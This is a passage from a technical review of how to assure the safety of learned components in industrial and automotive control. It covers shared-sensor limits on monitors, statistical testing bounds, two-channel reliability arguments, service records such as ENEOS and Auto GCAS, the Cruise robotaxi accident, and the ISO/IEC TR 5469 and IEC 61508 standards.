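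### Shared sensors and learned monitors

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller can miss the sensor faults that make the controller act wrongly. If the reactor's only thermometer sticks at 120 °C, the controller, the shield and the monitor all receive 120 °C, and the measured margin stays at 30 °C. Bollig shows more generally that if a faulty run and a healthy run produce identical readings, no monitor can tell them apart.

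A monitor can detect some shared faults. If a thermometer is stuck, a monitor with a heat model can detect that the reading did not change as expected when the cooling valve moved. While the valve stays still, a stuck thermometer looks the same as a working one in a steady reactor, so the fault may go unnoticed for hours. A second thermometer can expose the fault sooner, but one power failure or steam leak may disable both, which limits how much extra reliability an engineer can claim.

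A similar dependence arises inside the software when a monitor uses the learned component's own labels or internal values. FAME's rule applied only to objects the detector had labelled as pedestrians, so it missed the two "statues".

Learned monitors share the problem they are meant to solve, because their behaviour also comes from data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new data it gave them in 26.5%. Further training in service can correct such drift, but tests of earlier versions then no longer apply to the current one. Engineers can limit the consequences by letting a learned monitor order additional stops but never cancel a stop ordered by a simple, independent monitor. An error in the learned monitor then cannot disable that protection, provided that an unnecessary stop is itself safe.

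## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Proofs and monitors depend on quantities that engineers can only measure, such as how often a camera classifier misses a person. The direct way to measure them is to run the system and count its failures. A good system may not fail at all during the test, so the calculation has to work even when the count is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of running for $n$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives

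$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A failure-free run of length $n$ supports a failure rate of at most $3/n$ at 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the run without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule works for demands, so 300 demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 at 95% confidence.

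The hours in the table come from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). Each rate is the upper limit of a SIL band.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Years on one machine | Years for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ per hour (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 | 52 |
| $10^{-6}$ per hour (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 | 520 |
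| $10^{-7}$ per hour (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 | 5,200 |
| $10^{-8}$ per hour (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 | 52,000 |

Testers can split the hours across identical machines. A hundred robot cells running the same software in the same conditions would accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months, but they would need 34 years to reach the SIL 3 figure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft-like target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that even if engineers built a system this good, they would not know it until it had been in use for a very long time. *Software Reliability and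 the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4. Another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The test also rejects many good systems. If the true rate is $10^{-6}$ per hour, a tenth of the SIL 1 limit, the system has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours. After one failure, the 95% bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the unchanged system would need about 470,000 hours in total.

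Protective functions that seldom act are much easier to test. The reactor's trip might face a real demand once in ten years, so 300 would take 3,000 years, but a test rig could feed it 300 simulated temperature rises of 15 minutes each in 75 hours. Butler and Finelli recognise this exception and calculate that, at 0.1 s per test, testing to their target would take 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that handles an input a month. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts now are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

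### Conditions on the count

The formula treats a run as a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, engineers must therefore show that the software's response does not depend on earlier trials, that the chance of failure stays constant, and that someone detects every failure. Future inputs must also have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

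Learned components often violate these conditions. For example, 3,000 consecutive video frames of ten people amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If a classifier misses a person while the arm is elsewhere, there is no visible incident, so the failure may not be logged. If the log records only half of all failures, a log with no failures supports an upper bound of $6/n$ on the failure rate instead of $3/n$.

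Testing can also miss hidden influences on software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A million hours of testing without GPS interference would not have revealed this problem.

### Why retraining or a new site resets the count

Retraining a network invalidates its record of failure-free hours, just as it invalidates a proof about the old weights. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to ordinary software, where a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time. Engineers can compare the old and new networks on recorded inputs, but this gives little evidence about other inputs.

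A controller retrained every month accumulates at most about 730 hours per machine before the count restarts. That can support a claim of only about $4 \times 10^{-3}$ failures per hour. With 100 identical machines, the claim can be lowered to $4 \times 10^{-5}$, which is still too high for SIL 1.

Reliability growth models use the whole history of failures and fixes, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total test time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that occur most often tend to appear first, so later testing has to find rarer ones.

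A change of environment can undermine a failure-rate claim as much as a change to the model's weights. Suppose a robot cell's classifier fails dangerously once in a million hours in clear air and once in a thousand hours in steam. If steam is present 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. At a site where steam is present 10% of the time, the same classifier fails about 50 times as often.

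Engineers can reduce this problem by testing clear air and steam separately and weighting the results by how common each is at the new site. This works only for conditions they thought to test separately. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly suggests including more of the rare, high-impact events in test data, in proportion to their risk.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

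One way to reduce the testing is to let either of two channels bring the plant to a safe state. If each fails on 1 demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000. Their failures are not independent if some demands are harder for both channels. Suppose two camera systems each miss 10% of people in steam and nobody in clear air, and 10% of entries happen in steam. Each misses 1% of people overall. Even if their misses in steam are independent, both miss the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of entries, ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

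Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their work began with the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has a software protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. Nobody could plausibly claim that the software was free of faults, but the hard-wired system might be.

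Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let $p_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault that would make it fail on at least one possible demand. The proof has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, so a system failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
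3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design. If $p_A$ is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If each probability is 1 in 100, the bound is $10^{-4}$. Steam no longer invalidates the multiplication, because the second step already assumes that B, if imperfect, fails whenever A does.

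The bound averages over engineers' uncertainty about B. If a development process produces a perfect B 99 times in 100, then 99 plants out of 100 have a system that never fails, and the other may have one no better than A alone. A plant's owner cannot tell which kind of system the plant has.

This approach suits a learned component because the claim for A can be modest. After each retraining, 300 failure-free demands support the 1 in 100 claim, and the evidence for B stays valid as long as nobody changes B or its task. A similar bound applies to a monitor watching a continuously running controller. If 3,000 failure-free hours support a controller failure rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the product is $10^{-5}$ per hour. Testing the controller alone to that level would take 100 times as long.

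### Conditions, and the shared sensor

The theorem requires that each channel can make the plant safe by itself and that the two share almost no machinery. A "perfect" channel must also meet the real safety requirement, not just the written specification. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

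The two probabilities must also be known, or the assessor's beliefs about them must be independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the hazards. If they did, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both 0.019, and otherwise both are 0.001. Each averages 0.01, but their product averages $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly twice the simple bound.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared causes by adding a term $C$, the probability of a failure that defeats both channels:

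$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

If both channels rely on one sensor that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the total failure probability is $0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$. The sensor accounts for about 90% of this. The table shows how different improvements would change the total.

| Design | Sensor failures | Failures of both channels | Total per demand |
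|---|---|---|---|
| One shared sensor | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Channel A ten times better | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Sensor ten times better | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Second sensor added, with 5% of sensor failures affecting both | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |

In a neuro-symbolic system, the shared sensor is often a learned classifier. If the controller and the shield both use the same camera-based classifier to detect people in the zone, its miss rate goes into $C$, however carefully engineers have verified the shield.

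### Putting a number on "probably perfect"

One failed test shows that B is imperfect, but no finite number of successful tests proves it perfect. The evidence for a small $p_B$ is therefore mostly indirect: a simple design, a machine-checked proof, a specification that reviewers trust, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

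A track record from earlier projects would help. If a process has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next project a success probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. Showing 99% with 95% confidence would take 300 successes by the rule of three. The earlier projects would have to be similar to the new one, and a program that has not failed so far may still contain a fault. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, though an assessor would need them.

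Later work relaxes the demand for perfection. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second channel. If B's failure probability is at most $10^{-6}$ when it is quasi-perfect, this adds at most $10^{-6}$ to the bound. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo treat two channels that are both plainly imperfect. They start from the assessor's confidence that the channels' failures are no more closely linked than independent ones. This confidence must be high to be useful. If each channel fails on 1 in 100 demands and the assessor is 90% confident, the remaining 10% could contribute $0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-3}$ to the system's pfd, ten times the $10^{-4}$ for independent failures.

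### Bayesian replies

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes it by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the results. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the prior counts as $b$ hours of failure-free running. After $t_0$ real hours without failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

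$$\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

With no prior evidence, $b$ is zero, and a system that has run for 34 years without failure has an even chance of running for another 34. For a system tested for 1,000 hours to have an even chance of surviving a million hours, $b$ must be 999,000. Almost all of the confidence then comes from the prior, which itself needs evidence. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes seeking this evidence in the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

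A small doubt about the evidence can account for most of the estimated failure probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that engineers can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about a reliability claim. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a trip fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, but doesn't know how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail on every demand, making the overall failure probability about 0.011, eleven times the claimed limit. More testing helps only if it reduces the 1% doubt.

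An assessor can avoid stating a full prior by using a method that Littlewood and Rushby describe as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 100 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, not counting failures from shared causes.

Measurement can still be useful at modest reliability levels. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit such as $10^{-4}$, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

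### A statistical framework for automated driving

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They reject test driving as the sole evidence because it would take a large fleet many years. Instead, they estimate the failure probabilities of the system's parts and combine them in a simulation of hazardous scenarios.

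Their introductory example, with invented figures, has a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A Bayesian estimate adds one to each count and divides by 1,002, which gives failure probabilities of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, at least two fail together with probability

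$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

The saving depends on assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose heavy spray blinds two of the sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000. That adds $10^{-4}$, about nine times the original estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues call their calculation a first analysis, and their full framework includes a separate study of dependent performance. A factory that copied the method for a camera and a laser scanner would have to test both in the same steam, dust and glare, because separate tests cannot show how often they fail together.

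## Records of systems in service and of accidents

Systems in service build up operating hours under real conditions, so their records do not depend on how realistic a simulation was. But most published records come from the companies that built or ran the systems, and these companies report savings more often than failures.

### Cooling at Google's data centres

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a learned system that directly controls the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chooses the most efficient combination that satisfies its safety constraints. Several layers of protection surround this choice:

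- The system discards any action in which it has low confidence.
- It checks the remaining actions against limits set by the data-centre operators.
- The local control system checks the chosen action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.
- A monitor watches for violations during operation and moves the plant smoothly to a neutral state if one occurs.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

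When autonomous control began, each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than it had historically. Nine months later, it took about 30% less. The engineers had restricted the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao describe it as safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it violated a limit, fell back to the neutral state or needed an operator to take over, so its safety is much less well documented than its savings. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still quotes a 40% cut in cooling energy, a figure from a 2016 system whose recommendations people had to carry out.

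A related system has a more detailed public description. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane report trials at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Limits on the settings themselves are hard constraints, because the system considers only settings within the permitted range. Limits on later sensor readings depend on how the plant responds, and the engineers found these impossible to guarantee. Instead, several networks predict the highest value that a reading will reach, and the system discards an action unless

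$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread of the predictions, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the check is. Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 8 °C, the average prediction is 7.5 °C and $\alpha$ is 1. The action passes if the spread is 0.3 °C but fails if it is 0.6 °C. If all the networks make the same mistake, the spread is small and a bad action can pass. The building's own management system then applies further safety checks and can change the action.

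The learned system used about 9% less energy than Trane's conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The two controllers alternated daily so that they would run in similar weather. Luo and colleagues report that the system satisfied its constraints, but they permitted small violations of the limits on readings, so some readings may have fallen outside their limits. The networks were retrained every day, so no version could accumulate more than 24 failure-free hours, which is only enough to support a claim of at most about one failure every eight hours.

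*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

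A learned controller at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan has a longer record. It runs a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

The fullest account is a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, at a 2026 conference run by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk, and Yokogawa sponsored that coverage.

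The engineers first trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data and reviewed its behaviour. For the next six months, operators examined its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller began to operate the valves directly only after this. In the first major trial, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after it had controlled the valves for almost a year. Over that period, according to Sakura, seasonal temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. By the 2026 conference the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura attributed no problems to the model.

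Rules limit what the controller can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators can also switch the controller off and return to conventional control. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." In HSE's terms, the learned component performs ordinary control, and other equipment performs the safety functions.

For 840 hours without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour at 95% confidence. Four years of continuous operation without a failure, about 35,000 hours, would lower the bound to $9 \times 10^{-5}$, still nine times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. Even that bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the model never changed and that a "problem" includes every dangerous command, even those that the limits or interlocks stopped.

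### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a long service record as a monitor with a backup manoeuvre, although it has no learned component. When it predicts an imminent crash into the ground, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It resembles a Simplex architecture with the pilot in place of the untrusted controller.

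The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. Neither page is dated, so the difference may reflect one later save. Both organisations helped develop the system, as Weber (2024) notes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

In some saves, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an allied F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre before the system recovered the aircraft. A crash is less certain when the pilot is conscious and might have pulled up a moment later.

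The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Twelve saves are too few to confirm this. Even if the system had never failed when needed, 12 saves would support only a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Confirming 98% at the same confidence would take 149 saves without a failure.

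A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Combat Command lists activating only when needed as a design requirement, but that does not show how often the system activates unnecessarily.

Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground or sea in late 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force had only just begun to fit the automatic ground collision avoidance system at the time, so those deaths are weak evidence about how well it works. The system remains in service. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows a technician working on F-16 components in March 2026.

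### The Cruise robotaxi accident

Accident investigations can trace a failure step by step, which service records seldom do. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her for about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

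Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published the analysis with confidential parts blacked out. The analysis describes how the software responds to a collision. It estimates what the car has hit and which side of the car took the impact, then selects a stopping manoeuvre. Let $V$ mean that the object may be a person, $F$ that the impact was at the front, and $L$ that it was at the side. The part of the rule that mattered here was roughly

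$$(V \land F) \rightarrow \text{emergency stop}, \qquad (V \land L) \rightarrow \text{stop in the outermost lane}$$

The real rule has further conditions. The table compares the facts with the values that the software used.

| Symbol | Fact | Value in the software | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object may be a person ($V$) | True | True | Correct |
| The impact was at the front ($F$) | True | **False** | No emergency stop |
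| The impact was at the side ($L$) | False | **True** | Stop in the outermost lane |
| The car is already in the outermost lane | True | **False** | The car drove on to find a stopping place |

With these values, the rule ran as designed. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The failure was in symbol grounding, because the software's label, "side impact", did not match what had physically happened.

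The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was lying so low in front of the car that its lidars (laser distance sensors) detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car. The other false symbol came from the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the error about the impact's location.

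The car had largely lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but the first symbol was still right because the software cautiously treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The published description gives no similar default for the location of an impact and says the software assigned each one to the front, rear, left or right. An "unknown" value, of the kind Zheng and colleagues recommend, could have kept the car still.

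Cruise used deep learning to predict how road users would move. It redacted much of its description of the perception software, so readers cannot tell how much a learned model contributed to the faulty track. The rule would have failed the same way regardless of what kind of component supplied the false value.

The car stopped dragging the woman only because her body happened to disturb a wheel, which set off a monitor meant for a different hazard. Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel turned differently from the others. About four seconds after the car had started to pull over, the accumulated difference triggered a fallback state, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

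### What the investigators disagreed about

Investigators disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking when she landed in the lane, 0.78 s before impact, would have avoided the collision. The taxi's first brake command came 0.53 s after she landed. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

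That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 s before the taxi did. The taxi, travelling at about 28 km/h, was then roughly 23 metres from where it would hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop. It did not brake because its planner checked only whether other road users' paths would cross its own, not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian would collide with each other. The predicted paths already pointed to that collision almost two seconds before it happened. A rule that slowed the car near a likely collision in the next lane could have given it time to stop.

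Koopman also criticises the pull-over rule. Its purpose was to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, such a stop is not always the least risky option, because moving out of traffic usually helps but is dangerous when a person is under the car. Koopman wants the car to stay still until it has an unambiguous position for every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath. In Simplex terms, a car with a person underneath is not in a recoverable state for this manoeuvre.

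The car could also have waited for a human. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends remote confirmation before a car moves after hitting a pedestrian. But stationary cars block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier blockages may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move on quickly.

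Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision software in 950 vehicles. It says updated software would have kept the car stationary, and estimates that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. Before the accident, the fleet had driven about five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, the fleet had a 61% to 95% chance of driving that far without such a collision, so its record was weak evidence that the rule was safe.

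Koopman worked from the documents that Cruise commissioned and advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, likewise notes the heavy redactions and Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. The timing data are probably the most reliable part because they come from the car's own recordings, while the judgements about what was avoidable deserve more caution.

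### Why the best-documented case comes from the road

There appears to be no comparably detailed public investigation of a factory or process-plant accident involving a learned component. This absence is only weak evidence that such components are safe, because few of them control dangerous machinery directly, and those that do often sit behind conventional interlocks, as at ENEOS. If a learned controller gives a dangerous command and a trip stops the process, the only record may be an entry in the plant's own log.

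A road accident is much harder to keep private. In San Francisco, a bystander called emergency services, police collected evidence, and several of the taxi's cameras recorded the scene. Cruise also needed permits from two state agencies and had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. After the accident, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. A judge at one of the state agencies then directed the company to file the investigation report that contains Exponent's analysis.

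The same kind of failure could occur in a robot cell. An arm might be programmed to freeze after a frontal contact but retract after a glancing one. If a person's sleeve is caught and the software classifies the contact as glancing, the arm follows its rule exactly and pulls the person along.

### Near misses, new software and other safeguards

Even legally required reports can omit important facts. Cruise first classed the San Francisco accident as minor. According to Koopman, the company's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both failed to mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Near misses are even easier to overlook, because nobody is injured and often nobody outside the company knows. Official records can also leave out relevant events. When NHTSA investigated Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised, its table of crashes excluded the immobilisations, so it cannot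 show how often a cautious rule left a car standing in traffic.

A software update restarts the count of a system's operating experience, just as retraining restarts the count in a test. After the recall, the millions of miles that Cruise's fleet had driven were a record of collision software that the company intended to replace.

Field records also rarely show which layer of protection prevented harm. Suppose the reactor's learned controller gives ten dangerous commands a year, and the trip fails to stop one in 100 of them. An accident would then occur about once in ten years, and the plant would have a 67% chance of running for four years without one. A plant whose controller never gives a dangerous command could have the same accident record. Four years without an accident at ENEOS therefore cannot show how much of the safety came from the learned controller and how much from its limits,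 the interlocks and the operators.

Operators could separate these contributions by recording every command that a safeguard blocks, along with the software version and the state of the plant. ENEOS had a good opportunity to do this during the six months when people reviewed the controller's recommendations, since the ones they rejected show how it might have behaved unsupervised. Control Global does not report how many they rejected. If the rule-based limits had stopped 39 dangerous commands and an interlock had stopped one more, engineers would know that the controller was unsafe on its own and could estimate that the limits miss about one dangerous command in 40.

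## What safety standards and EU law require

At ENEOS Materials, conventional equipment performs the safety functions. Existing standards cover such equipment in detail. They give much less guidance on using a learned component inside a safety function, and several documents meant to fill this gap are still drafts.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades AI elements

The main international guidance published so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose full text the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not address AI, except for some that forbid it.

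The report grades each AI element in two ways. The technology class depends on how far known safety methods can establish the properties that the element needs:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the element using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that establish the remaining properties.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

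One product can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be Class I, because engineers can review them like other software, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. In the reactor, a hand-written shield would be Class I even if the controller behind it was not.

Engineers choose the required properties case by case, so the class also depends on what the network is used for. The same kind of network might be Class II when it is an ordinary controller that must not trip the plant too often, but Class III when it is the only means of detecting a person.

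The usage level depends on how directly the AI affects a safety function. The examples in the table come from the reactor and the robot cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | A camera classifier whose output stops the robot arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, unable to make decisions automatically | A network that looks for faults in the trip's sensors and reports them |
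| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make decisions automatically | A language model that writes the trip's program |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A language model that writes the program for a display of sensor faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
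| D | Outside the safety function, and too well separated to affect it | A model on an isolated computer that forecasts product quality |

TR 5469 then combines the two grades.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing risk-reduction concepts | A set of requirements for that level, drawn from existing concepts and additional methods | No suitable set known in 2024 |
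| D | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts |

At levels A1 to C, all learning must take place during development, because a model that keeps adjusting itself gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Only a level D element may continue learning in service.

The scheme is more useful for locating a problem than for solving it, because engineers have to assemble the "appropriate set of requirements" that the Class II cells call for themselves, using the report's later chapters and examples.

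### Limits that a supervisor can impose

TR 5469 favors systems that can tolerate an AI failure over systems that rely on better AI alone. It describes three arrangements, which engineers can combine: a conventional backup that the system can switch to, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several models that vote.

According to its clause on supervisors, 10.2.3, simple limits can restrict a learned component so heavily that it behaves just like the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using the component. Suppose the reactor's supervisor forbids any valve opening below 0.6. At that opening, the coolant lowers the temperature by 3 °C per step, exactly as much as the reaction raises it, so the temperature can never rise. The limit is safe, but a reactor that starts at 120 °C can never reach a more productive temperature, and the controller can only choose whether and how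 fast to cool it.

A looser limit can fail in the opposite way, as a limit on the current temperature does in the reactor. The clause therefore recommends barrier functions and related methods for systems with dynamics.

The supervisor's monitor may also use AI, but engineers then have to justify how independent it is of the component it watches. If they use several networks, the report suggests varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It also accepts verification and simulation as ways to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. Simulation takes many runs to support such a claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated demands without a joint failure support a claim that the joint failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and only for demands like the simulated ones.

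In an option closer to neuro-symbolic design, a person extracts knowledge from a trained model and writes it as ordinary software. That software might be Class I, but reviewers would still have to check it for mistakes carried over from the network.

### IEC 61508 in 2010 and in its third edition

The software part of the 2010 edition, which is still current, lists AI in a table of design techniques, but only for correcting faults. The table makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice to the assessor.

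That entry is too narrow to settle whether a camera classifier may stop a robot. The larger obstacle is that the standard relies on development from a specification. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a British engineering institution, points out that AI is built using very different methods from those that conventional safety standards recommend.

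Voting on the final draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for Part 1, still listed it as in development in mid-November, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

The new edition adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes", which IEC's entry for Part 4 lists among the new definitions. The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's consultation page of the same title, covers software as follows:

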